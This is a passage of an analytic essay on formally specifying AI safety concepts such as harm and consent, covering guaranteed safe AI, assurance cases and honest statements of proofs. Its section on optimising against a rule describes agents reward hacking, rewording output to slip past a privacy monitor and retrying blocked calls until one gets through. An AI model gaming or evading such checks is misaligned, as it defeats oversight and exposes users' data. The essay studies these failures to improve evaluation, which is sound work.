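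Published results have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues used an automated procedure to decide which specifications were faithful, and compared it with human analysis of 50 specifications per model. Agreement was moderate (kappa between 0.51 and 0.57), so their figure of a quarter is approximate.

### What happens when a system is optimised against the rule

The rates in the invented example describe an agent that has never had a reason to avoid the rule, and they can change quickly once the agent has one. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

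Suppose the shop trains its agent with a penalty for every flagged transcript. Of the 80 violations that the rule used to catch, the agent stops committing 40. In the other 40, it learns to describe the customer's house instead of quoting her address. The 20 violations that the rule always missed continue, because nothing discourages them. There are now 60 violations per 1,000 transcripts, and the rule catches none. The agent commits fewer violations, but the false-pass rate has risen from 20% to 100%. If the shop relied on its old test, which showed the rule catching 80% of violations, it would see no flags and conclude that no violations remained.

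*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in training, whether the score comes from people, an AI judge or a program that checks the output. Early in training, high scores reflect real quality, but later the model learns to produce output that only looks good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that when a measure omits something people care about, optimisation can sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the measure, and nobody can predict when this will begin.

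The effect can occur without training, because choosing among many outputs is also a form of optimisation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested this by using a learned verifier to pick the best of *N* outputs. As *N* grew, the verifier's score for the winner kept rising, but the winner's true quality peaked at around *N* = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by *N* = 2,048. When the outputs were instead chosen by a verifier that executed them, true quality rose steadily to 0.83. So optimisation did no damage when the check was correct. With the learned verifier, errors became more common among the winners as *N* grew, because an output that the verifier overrated was likely to win.

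The same can happen with tests written as code. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that as AI systems revised programs to score well on a public evaluation, the gap between their public and private evaluation scores widened with the number of steps. Asking the systems to reflect on their own work helped only in a narrow range of conditions.

An agent can search for gaps in the rule while it works. When a monitor such as FORGE blocks a call, the agent can keep trying alternatives until one gets through. This selects for whatever the rule accepts, including its false passes.

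A random sample of ordinary transcripts will therefore underestimate the false-pass rate of any rule that an agent has reason to get around. Somebody has to look for false passes deliberately, as the Codeforces competitors did. The shop could show the rule to outsiders and pay them for every transcript that the rule passes and the panel rejects. It could also train a copy of the agent against the rule and have the panel read the transcripts that pass. These cases prove that a gap exists, but they don't show how often the agent will use it. To measure that, the panel has to judge a fresh random sample from the trained agent, and another after each round of training.

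### Whose verdict counts

No one can settle what "harm" or "consent" means in the way that a programmer can settle what they mean by "remove the duplicates from this list."

Exercises for students are an intermediate case. One of Cunha and Macedo's requirements is that "a professor cannot teach colleagues", and over the years students have submitted 312 different wrong formalisations of it. Many students at first take "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the official solution takes it to mean professors who teach some course together. Cunha and Macedo argue that professors can also be students, and that the broader reading would prevent them from ever enrolling in a course, since every course is taught by a professor.

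The argument is good, and it doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. Evaluators can settle some disputes about safety concepts in the same way. The shop, for instance, can hardly have meant its privacy policy to stop deliveries. But consistency with other rules won't settle every dispute. Cunha and Macedo could also declare their reading correct because they set the exercise, whereas a safety team that did the same would be deciding for people who never agreed to it.

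Suppose the shop's first panel were its own compliance staff and the second were customers. The 30 transcripts on which they differ would no longer look like random variation between equally good judges. Perhaps the customers object to the agent telling a supplier what they bought, while the staff consider it routine. A majority vote would let the larger group decide. The shop should measure the rule against each panel separately and publish both results. It may still have to choose one panel's verdicts as the standard, since the rule must either flag those transcripts or pass them. If it chooses the staff's, it can claim that the rule agrees with its compliance department about consent, which is weaker than claiming that the agent never shares data without consent.

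## Deciding whether to specify the whole concept, a part or none

After enough rounds of testing and correction, the shop's rule about personal data might closely match its evaluators' judgments. But some researchers argue that no formal specification can completely match a concept like harm. If they are right, a formaliser should give up on defining such a concept completely and decide what to prove instead.

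### An information-theoretic argument about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, presents this as a theorem. Let *O* be the true verdict on a randomly chosen case, harmful or not, and let *I* be what the specification tells us about it. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to the theorem, some always remains:

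$$I(O;I)<H(O)$$

The remaining uncertainty about the verdict is *H*(*O*) − *I*(*O*;*I*), which equals *H*(*O*|*I*), the uncertainty for someone who knows the specification's answer. In the shop's invented test, the panel rejected 10% of transcripts, so *H*(*O*) is 0.47 bits. The rule removes 0.22 bits and leaves 0.25. A rule that agreed with the panel on every transcript would leave 0 bits. So the theorem amounts to the claim that no specification settles every case, and it matters whether Young proves this or assumes it.

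The proof sketch starts from the premise that harm is external to the specification, so *O* contains information that *I* lacks. A perfect specification would determine *O* completely, which contradicts this first step. But the first step already assumes that something is missing. If "external" only means that people had the concept before anyone wrote the specification, the step is false. People could tell even numbers from odd ones before anyone wrote a rule about last digits, and the rule is right about every number. If "external" means that no specification can determine the concept, the proof assumes its conclusion.

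Young's definitions make the problem worse. Young defines the true verdicts as a function that classifies every state as harmful or not, and a specification as a set of rules that does the same. One possible set of rules therefore gives all the true verdicts, though perhaps nobody will ever find it. But the theorem implies that no such set can exist.

A later version of the claim, in Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), covers only concepts that are ambiguous or depend on context. Young derives the inequality from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't add information about its source. But that result shows only that *I*(*O*;*I*) is at most *H*(*O*), so the two could be equal. The restriction doesn't help, because Young expresses it as *H*(*O*) > 0, which only means that some cases are harmful and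 some aren't. For example, whether a randomly chosen whole number below 100 is even is unambiguous, yet it has an entropy of one bit.

Young also proposes the ratio *I*(*O*;*I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A specification that accepted every harmful case and rejected every harmless one would get a perfect score of 1, because reversing its verdicts would give the correct ones. The rates of false passes and false alarms are much better measures.

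The argument does work when a verdict depends on something the specification can't refer to, as in the deception scenarios whose honest and deceptive versions had the same questions and answers. But this proves only that one vocabulary is too limited, and a richer one may be enough.

Young concedes that the theorem relies on disputable assumptions about formal systems and external reference. The conclusion may still be true. Open texture is a better reason to believe it, though that gives no estimate of how many cases a specification will get wrong.

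### A theorem about safe and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system can't be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, so it answers every problem correctly or abstains. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

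The proof adapts the work of Gödel and Turing. In the simplest version, a system *A* always gives an answer when asked whether a program halts, though the answer may be "don't know". A program *G* asks *A* whether *G* itself halts. If *A* answers yes, *G* runs forever, and otherwise *G* stops at once, so a yes would be false. If *A* is safe, it doesn't answer yes, so *G* stops. Anybody who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and conclude that *G* halts, but *A* can't give that answer. So a human can solve a problem that *A* can't, which means *A* isn't an AGI.

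This is a real proof, but it defines "safe" as never making a false claim, which has little to do with harm. By that definition, a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for making a poison is safe, as is an agent that deletes a stranger's files without claiming anything, while a chatbot that once gets the date of a battle wrong is unsafe. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether anyone can specify harm or prove that an agent avoids it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments may use other, more practical interpretations of safety and trust, and they mention the difficulty of specifying safety objectives as a separate problem.

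Their definition of an AGI is also demanding, because a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. They acknowledge that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Some obvious ways around the theorem fail. A new version of *A* could give the right answer about *G*, but one can then write another program that runs the new version on that program's own code. Tolerating errors doesn't help much either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that either estimate a program's probability of halting or abstain, and that count as safe if their estimates are within 0.25 of the true probability. If a safe system always finishes, it abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

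People sometimes use the halting problem in a similar way to argue that nobody can verify software in general. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one participant replies that engineers don't need to, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. Another, who considers the more ambitious proposals wildly unrealistic, agrees that engineers can prove that a piece of C code never runs two motors in opposite directions at once.

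### The five marks and the PDF project

A more persuasive argument comes from people who tried to write specifications and failed. Galois is a company that applies formal methods for clients such as the US government. The essay Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* lists five characteristics of the most useful formal specifications:

- They use relatively simple mathematics.
- People can reason with them easily.
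- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
- The system's designers and users agree that it should match them.
- They don't change much when the system does.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit these requirements naturally, and they are also the best-known successes of formal verification. Under the essay's hypothesis, once a good specification exists, the only obstacle to verification is the resources it takes. Most other systems have no such specification, and according to the essay, there is reason to believe that nobody can write one for many of them.

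Its main example is the PDF document format, which Galois spent several years formalising for SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Although PDF seems like an easy case, with a well-maintained standard and an enormous number of example files, Galois could classify only a minority of the files in a large collection as either clearly following the standard or clearly malformed in a way that exploits a weakness in the software.

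People who can't open a file tend to blame the program they are using, so PDF readers repair faulty files. Each reader does this in its own way, and two readers may interpret the same file differently. The fact that a reader accepts a file is therefore poor evidence that the file follows the standard, as Robinson (2020) argues in *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers*. By the end of the project, Galois had a formal specification that described neither what real readers do nor what its writers thought readers should do.

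The essay's title overstates what this shows, because it is easy to write a precise definition of a PDF. The code of any one reader determines which files that reader opens. But nobody has a definition that the others would accept. Trying to write one was still useful. DARPA reports that the project's participants proposed 117 clarifications to the international standard, of which 88 have been resolved and approved. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues, in *Daedalus*, describe a reference program for reading PDFs that they developed with the PDF Association. When a red team attacked it along with several others, it was the only one found to be free of defects. But no amount of review seems to remove every ambiguity from the standard. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes one that turned up after 13 years of updates.

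Harm is a worse candidate for formal specification than PDF on most of the five marks. A file has a beginning and an end, but an agent's actions can harm people who have never heard of the agent. Evaluators also disagree about the default that a definition of harm should use. Authorisation is a better candidate, at least inside an organisation that records who may do what.

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, is more hopeful about getting people to agree. It describes writing large specifications as mainly a social process, and estimates that 8 to 10 of them, for essential components such as operating systems and databases, would take 100 to 120 person-years. Evaluators could negotiate safety concepts in the same way, but companies negotiating a technical standard usually all want their products to work together, while the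 shop's staff and customers may want different verdicts.

### A short statement with a very long proof

The Riemann hypothesis has been much easier to specify than PDF, though far harder to prove. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The formal statement amounts to this:

$$\forall s\in\mathbb{C}:\;\big(\zeta(s)=0\,\wedge\, s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\,\wedge\, s\neq1\big)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

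In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean accepted all 175,187 of its modules. But no program could check that the formula above is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully vetted that statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

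Even here, the first attempt had a possible flaw. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that it lacked the condition *s* ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the condition makes no difference, but nobody knew that when Loeffler and Stoll wrote the statement.

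Some theorems need much longer statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that somebody managed to prove it.

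That kind of evidence is much weaker for a safety specification. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows all the numbers to be 0, which makes it false. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and probably discover why. But a definition of harm that leaves out half of all harms makes the proof easier, so people are less likely to notice the mistake.

### Partial, stricter and indirect specifications

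When nobody can specify a whole concept, a formaliser can still specify something useful. Suppose an office wants to protect itself from malicious PDFs. Of every 1,000 it receives, 200 clearly follow the standard and are harmless, 50 are clearly malicious, and 750 are unclear. Of the unclear files, 30 are in fact malicious. (These numbers are invented.) The office could use any of three rules:

| Rule | Malicious files that can do damage | Harmless files blocked |
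|---|---|---|
| Partial: block clearly malicious files | 30 | 0 |
| Stricter: block everything except clearly good files | 0 | 720 |
| Indirect: open every file on an isolated computer | 0, if the isolation holds | 0 |

A partial specification covers only part of the concept, so its errors are false passes. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) tried something similar on 120 test files, most of them designed to break the rules of the PDF format. A rule that flagged any file rejected by at least two programs produced no false alarms but missed 15% of the bad files. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new files.

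A partial specification can also exclude dangers that its author never thought of. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives an example in *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, part of his essay series *Structure and Guarantees*. An online service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be positive, so it could answer that 2 + 2 is 5. But a proof that the service meets this specification also shows that no attacker can run arbitrary code on it, because such an attacker could make it output 0. The proof doesn't exclude a weaker attack that can only change one positive answer into another. Chlipala also warns that authors sometimes overlook an entire kind of requirement, such as that a program's running time not leak secrets.

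Chlipala mentions two possible rules for a shopping agent. One forbids orders that would exceed the user's credit limit, and the other forbids orders the user hasn't explicitly approved. The first is partial, because it allows the agent to buy a hundred unwanted umbrellas if the total is within the limit. The second is stricter than most users need. It would stop the agent from replacing a sold-out brand of rice with another at the same price, even if the user would have been happy with the substitute.

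Whether a stricter rule is worth its false alarms depends on how many of the unclear cases are bad. If *q* is that share, and *c*<sub>pass</sub> and *c*<sub>alarm</sub> are the costs of one false pass and one false alarm, the stricter rule is better than the partial one when

$$q\,c_{\text{pass}}>(1-q)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$$

In the office, *q* is 30/750, or 4%, so the stricter rule is better if letting a malicious file through does more than 24 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, which it probably does. But the stricter rule blocks 78% of all harmless files, and an office that lost that many would soon switch it off. The value of *q* can also change, because attackers who learn that unclear files get through will send more of them, which makes the partial rule worse over time.

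An indirect specification avoids the concept. Chlipala's example is memory safety, which means roughly that the parts of a program can't interfere with memory that isn't theirs. Programmers agree that the language Rust is memory-safe and that C is not, but they have trouble defining the term. matklad (2025), in *Memory Safety Is …*, criticises several definitions for treating memory safety as a property of the wrong kind of thing, such as one run of a program, when it is a property of a language's implementation.

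Chlipala thinks that verification engineers don't need a definition of memory safety. They value memory safety because it lets them specify and prove each part of a program separately, without worrying that another part will overwrite its memory. If they do this and combine the results into a theorem about what the whole program does, they already have what they wanted from memory safety, even though the theorem doesn't mention it.

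An indirect specification works for memory safety because memory safety is a means to something that engineers can specify. Deception is often a means too, so requiring every test to pass can remove an agent's reason to hide skipped ones. Avoiding harm is usually the goal itself, and the nearest equivalent is to limit something that causing harm requires. Young proposes hardware that limits a robot's force, speed and reach whatever its software does. Engineers could verify such limits without defining harm, and a weak enough arm couldn't crush anyone's hand, but it could still give a patient the wrong pills. An indirect specification therefore needs a separate argument about which harms it prevents, and that argument will usually be informal.

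### Choosing among them

A formaliser should try to specify a whole concept only if evaluators agree about nearly all the cases the agent will meet and the specification can refer to everything their verdicts depend on. Permission to issue refunds might qualify if a shop has a complete written policy and records every payment.

The blog post *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* suggests that a partial specification is complete enough if its user is happy with whatever it leaves open. For example, someone who asks for a program to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether it multiplies by 1.6 or 1.609. This test is harder to pass when an agent can gain from the gaps, since it may find the worst behaviour the specification allows. Evaluators should then ask whether they could accept that behaviour, not just the behaviour they expect.

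A stricter rule makes most sense when a false pass would do irreversible damage and a false alarm does little harm. Developers can often make false alarms less disruptive by letting a person overrule them. If an agent must ask before it deletes any file, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds, though users who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

Indirect specifications suit people who care about an effect and don't need to decide whether the concept applies. They are less suitable when a contract or law uses the concept. A company that promises its customers memory-safe software needs a definition of memory safety, even if its engineers can work without one.

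Sometimes it is better to write no specification. Evaluators may disagree about whether a companion chatbot should comfort a grieving user with a lie, and may find no stricter or indirect rule that they all accept. Writing a formula would then mostly impose the writer's opinion. People can instead keep judging such cases one at a time. This is slow, and judging one case proves nothing about the next, but people can change their minds when they see the next case.

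One agent may need several of these approaches. The shop could specify its refund policy completely, forbid the agent to send a customer's address to anyone but that customer and approved couriers, and deny the agent access to card numbers so that it can't reveal them. It could let its evaluators judge whether the agent flatters customers too much.

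## Stating what a proof shows

Most people who rely on a proof about an AI system won't read it, so the developer has to tell them in words what it shows. This is hardest when the proof concerns the system's effects on the world, because the proof then depends on a world model as well as a specification. The best-known proposal for such proofs is guaranteed safe AI.

### Specification, world model, verifier and certificate

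*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a verifier check a powerful AI system, or each of its outputs, before the system acts on the world. The verifier would use a world model to work out the possible effects and check them against a specification of acceptable ones. If the check succeeds, the verifier would issue a certificate that other people can check. The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does.

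Suppose an AI system schedules the cooling of a vaccine store, and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 8 °C. In the world model, the store warms by 0 to 2 °C an hour when the cooling is off. The store is at 4 °C, and the system proposes to switch the cooling off for an hour and a half. The temperature can reach at most 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7 °C, so the verifier certifies the schedule. It would reject a two-hour break because the store could reach 8 °C.

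| Link | In the vaccine store | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stay below 8 °C | Vaccines kept below 8 °C remain usable |
| World model | At most 2 degrees an hour | Nothing warms the store faster |
| Verifier | A program that calculates the highest possible temperature | The program has no bugs and covers every case the model allows |
| Certificate | The calculation for this schedule | The cooling unit follows this schedule and no other |

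The specification is already faulty, because it allows a schedule that freezes the vaccines, and freezing ruins many of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is much harder to specify. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, since the effects of advice depend on many facts about the person who takes it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. They also call harm vague, and warn that any simpler proxy for it is subject to Goodhart's law. Their scale of specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want". They don't say that anyone has to reach level 7, and they suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as a computer that provably nobody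 can log into without the right credentials.

### The objection that the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach doesn't solve the problem, because developers who once had to convince people that a system was safe must now convince them that the world model matches the world closely enough, which no proof can establish. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson argues similarly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The vaccine store shows how strong this objection is, since the proof takes one line of arithmetic and all the difficulty lies in establishing the figure of 2 degrees an hour. The certificate would look the same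 if that figure were wrong.

A reply to both critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model. Its main answer is that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which means that the range of behaviour it allows includes whatever really happens. For example, "between 0 and 2 degrees" is correct whether the store warms by 0.3 degrees an hour or by 1.9. This answers Dickson's complaint that a guarantee would need detailed data on the initial state of the world, but not the main objection, because someone still has to establish that the store never warms by more than 2 degrees an hour. If a worker props the door open and it warms by 5 degrees an hour, it will reach 11.5 °C under the certified schedule. The modeller can allow for open doors only after thinking of them, and may overlook them as the designers at Thule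 overlooked the moon.

The reply also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches control to a simpler backup system if they differ. In the vaccine store, a thermometer could do this by switching the cooling back on. This works well when sensors detect the problem in time to recover, but it wouldn't help a customer whose address an agent had already emailed to a stranger.

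Both Dalrymple and colleagues and the reply point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. I find this the most convincing answer. An engineer can dispute the figure of 2 degrees, but nobody can inspect an assumption that is implicit in a model's training data. However, this answer overlooks that real-world trials include whatever is there, even if nobody has listed it, so a developer with a proof still needs them.

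Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Dickson says most advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also allows bounds on probability. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. This is a serious problem for proofs about the model itself, but a verifier that checks each output doesn't have to look at the weights; the vaccine store's verifier, for example, needs only the schedule.

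Dickson's claim that guarantees will at best cover short periods is partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for it. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at 0.1% an hour, the bound is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. The reply proposes certifying short periods repeatedly. The verifier then only needs to show that the backup system could still bring everything back to safety after the next few steps. This seems workable for machines with a safe state to return to. But a proof can't supply the value of ε, which has to come from experience with the model.

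The sharpest disagreement is about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a narrower test of whether any protein the sequence codes for could help a virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The reply acknowledges that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the full scheme is currently too hard. Replacing "safe for humans" with "can't enter a cell" makes the problem more tractable. But Dalrymple and colleagues' own specification for such machines also covers toxic substances, which a test for viral entry could miss.

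In their reply, the defenders of guaranteed safe AI concede that it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. It suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The critics and defenders therefore largely agree about harm and deception in conversation.

### What became of the programme

Since 2024, the British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

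In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The programme moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. One project Dalrymple favours is a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of the power grid or water supply.

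Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director of the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA attributes the programme's move to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to any failure to write specifications, so the move does not prove the critics right. But good specifications are easier to find in the new area. An earlier American programme had already shown that verified software components, including an operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann also accepts much of the critics' main point. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also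 funds tools that help people examine both, for instance by looking for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### A proof inside an assurance case

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to combine proofs and calculations with other evidence. They do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

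Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe traditional safety engineering in eight steps and find only three of them in guaranteed safe AI: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include hazard analysis, which looks for ways the system could cause harm, and requirements validation, which checks that the requirements deal with all of them. They report that all accidents of modern aircraft have resulted from failures in validating requirements, often along with mistakes in earlier steps, and none from a failure of verification. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could pose.

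Aircraft manufacturers use very little formal verification, so more proofs would apparently have prevented few of these accidents. The comparison is limited because engineers understand how aircraft software works, whereas a learned system is itself hard to verify. It still suggests that a developer shouldn't spend the whole safety budget on the proof.

The shop with the customer-service agent could build a small assurance case around its rule on personal data. Suppose it has corrected the rule to count an order for delivery as consent, and has tested the new version on 1,000 fresh transcripts. Its compliance staff reject 104 of them, and the rule passes 22 of those. The rule also flags 11 of the 896 transcripts that the staff accept. (These numbers are invented too.) It therefore passes 907 transcripts in all, of which the staff reject 2.4%. The shop wants to claim that at most 4% of the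 agent's future conversations will break its privacy policy, in the staff's judgment. That follows from four smaller claims:

- The monitor blocks every action that the rule forbids. A proof supports this.
- Everything the agent sends goes through the monitor. Engineers have inspected the network.
- Among conversations like those in the test, the staff would reject at most 4% of the ones the rule passes. The test supports this.
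- Future conversations will be like those in the test. The shop has only an informal argument for this.

The proof supports only the first of the four claims. If the shop thinks there is a 0.1% chance that this claim is false, and chances of 2%, 5% and 10% for the others, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 17.1%. A perfect proof would reduce that maximum to 17%.

Bloomfield and Rushby want anyone who writes an assurance case to look for reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters, and to record each one with an answer. A defeater that nobody can refute has to appear in the finished case as a remaining risk. The last of the shop's claims has a defeater, because the shop recorded the transcripts with the monitor switched off, and an agent that rewords blocked messages will send ones unlike those in the test. The shop can repeat the test with the monitor running or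 state the risk.

### Approval and fidelity

People are most likely to take for granted the claim that the rule matches the policy, because somebody with authority has usually signed it off. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), which sets out a framework for safety-critical engineering, treats approving a formalisation as an act that somebody performs and records, and its fidelity to the requirement as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. That fidelity may remain imperfect after approval.

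Tan labels each condition that a guarantee depends on by what supports it: a proof, data, an authorised decision or an engineering judgment. The labels keep readers from mistaking a manager's decision for a measurement. In the shop's case, the 30-day limit on consent is an authorised decision, and the claim that the network has no other exit is an engineering judgment.

The doubt that remains after approval has a symbol of its own:

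$$\gamma=\Pr(\text{satisfies the formalisation but not the requirement}\mid\text{the check admits it})$$

For the shop, γ is about 22/907, or 2.4%, and the false-pass rate is 22/104, or 21%. Both figures count the same 22 transcripts, so a developer who reports only the smaller one makes the results look better. Tan notes that γ is defined only if every case either meets the requirement or doesn't. If customers and compliance staff disagree about the policy, each group has its own γ.

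Tan also uses γ to compare a checked AI system with the process it replaces. Let *a* be the share of cases that the check admits and *q* the old process's error rate on those same cases. If the check never admits anything that violates the formalisation, and the old process or something equally good handles the rejected cases, the share of correct results changes by

$$a\,(q-\gamma)$$

Suppose a human clerk would have broken the policy in 1% of the conversations that the rule passes. Then the change is 0.907 × (0.01 − 0.024), or about −0.013, which means the agent with its proven monitor would cause about 13 more violations per 1,000 conversations than the clerk.

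The framework also covers requirements that a formalisation leaves out. If reviewers look only at what they think the formal check doesn't cover, nobody checks the requirements they wrongly think it does cover. The shop's reviewers might stop reading messages to couriers because the rule covers couriers, although it doesn't account for what the courier will do with an address.

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. A design program written by AI passed all 23 automatic checks. Some of the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but a test had not given sufficient evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough. Under the framework, those results did not count as passes and went to an engineer. This is a single study by the framework's developer, so it shows that the method is usable but not that it makes designs safer.

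### Assumptions behind ordinary evaluations

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations rest on assumptions. An evaluation that doesn't state them can look more reassuring than a proof with a long list of assumptions. To find out whether a model has dangerous abilities, evaluators think of ways it could do harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for them, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If it can't, they infer that it is probably safe. That inference requires them to assume that they have thought of every important threat, that a model which fails the simpler task would also fail the dangerous one, and that they have brought out the model's full abilities.

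Two of these assumptions have counterparts in a proof. An overlooked threat resembles an omission from the world model, and a badly chosen task resembles an unfaithful specification. A proof does better on the remaining assumption, because it covers every case in the model, including those no tester would try. Suppose evaluators ask the shop's agent for another customer's address 500 times, in independent trials, and it always refuses. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%, but only for requests like those they made, and someone trying to steal an address will look for a different kind.

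Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think some of the assumptions may be justifiable when the danger is misuse by people, but they see no way at present to justify several of them for AI systems that act on their own. Halting development is much more contentious than publishing assumptions. Publication is useful even without the threat of a halt, since it lets readers compare an evaluation and a proof on equal terms.

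### A model statement and an overstated one

For its rule on personal data, the shop could publish the following. The details are invented.

> The shop proved that the monitor blocks every tool call that, according to the monitor's records, version 2 of the shop's data-sharing rule forbids. The proof covers every possible sequence of calls, whatever the agent does. It assumes that the agent can send information only through tools the monitor controls, including the chat reply tool. Engineers inspected the network and found no other route. The proof also assumes that the records correctly state who will receive a message, what data it contains and who has consented, but a classifier supplies some of these records and sometimes makes mistakes. It further assumes that the proof checker and the monitor's hardware work correctly. The shop decided that consent lasts 30 days and that an order for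 delivery counts as consent to give the courier the customer's address. To test the rule, compliance staff judged 1,000 new transcripts without seeing the rule's verdicts. The rule and classifier together passed 22 of the 104 transcripts that the staff rejected (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 30%) and flagged 11 of the 896 that the staff accepted (1.2%). A panel of customers rejected 123 of the same transcripts, of which the rule passed 41 (33%). The monitor was off when the agent produced these transcripts, so the rule may miss more violations if an agent rewords blocked messages. Outside testers got past the rule by describing a customer's house instead of giving the address. The rule doesn't consider whether customers understood what they agreed to, whether they could have refused, or what recipients do with the data, so staff read 50 conversations a week to look for these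 problems. This statement expires if the shop changes the agent, the tools or the rule, or uses the monitor's verdicts in training, and the shop will then repeat the tests.

A marketing department might turn this into the text in the left-hand column:

| Overstated version | Error |
|---|---|
| "Our AI agent is mathematically proven to protect your privacy." | The proof is about the monitor, not the agent, and the rule covers only part of privacy. It doesn't limit how long the shop keeps data, for example. |
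| "It can never share your data without your consent." | The rule passed 22 transcripts in which the staff found a violation. "Never" applies only to what the rule forbids and the records correctly describe. |
| "This guarantee holds in every situation." | The proof covers every sequence of calls in the model. It doesn't cover a route that bypasses the monitor. |
| "Our compliance department has confirmed that the rule expresses our privacy policy." | The department approved the rule. Its own staff's verdicts show that the rule and the policy differ. |
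| "In tests, the rule agreed with experts 97% of the time." | The figure is correct, but a rule that never flagged anything would have scored 90%. It hides the fact that about a fifth of the violations got through. |
| "You no longer have to rely on human judgment." | People chose the 30-day limit, judged the test cases and still have to decide whether consent was genuine. |

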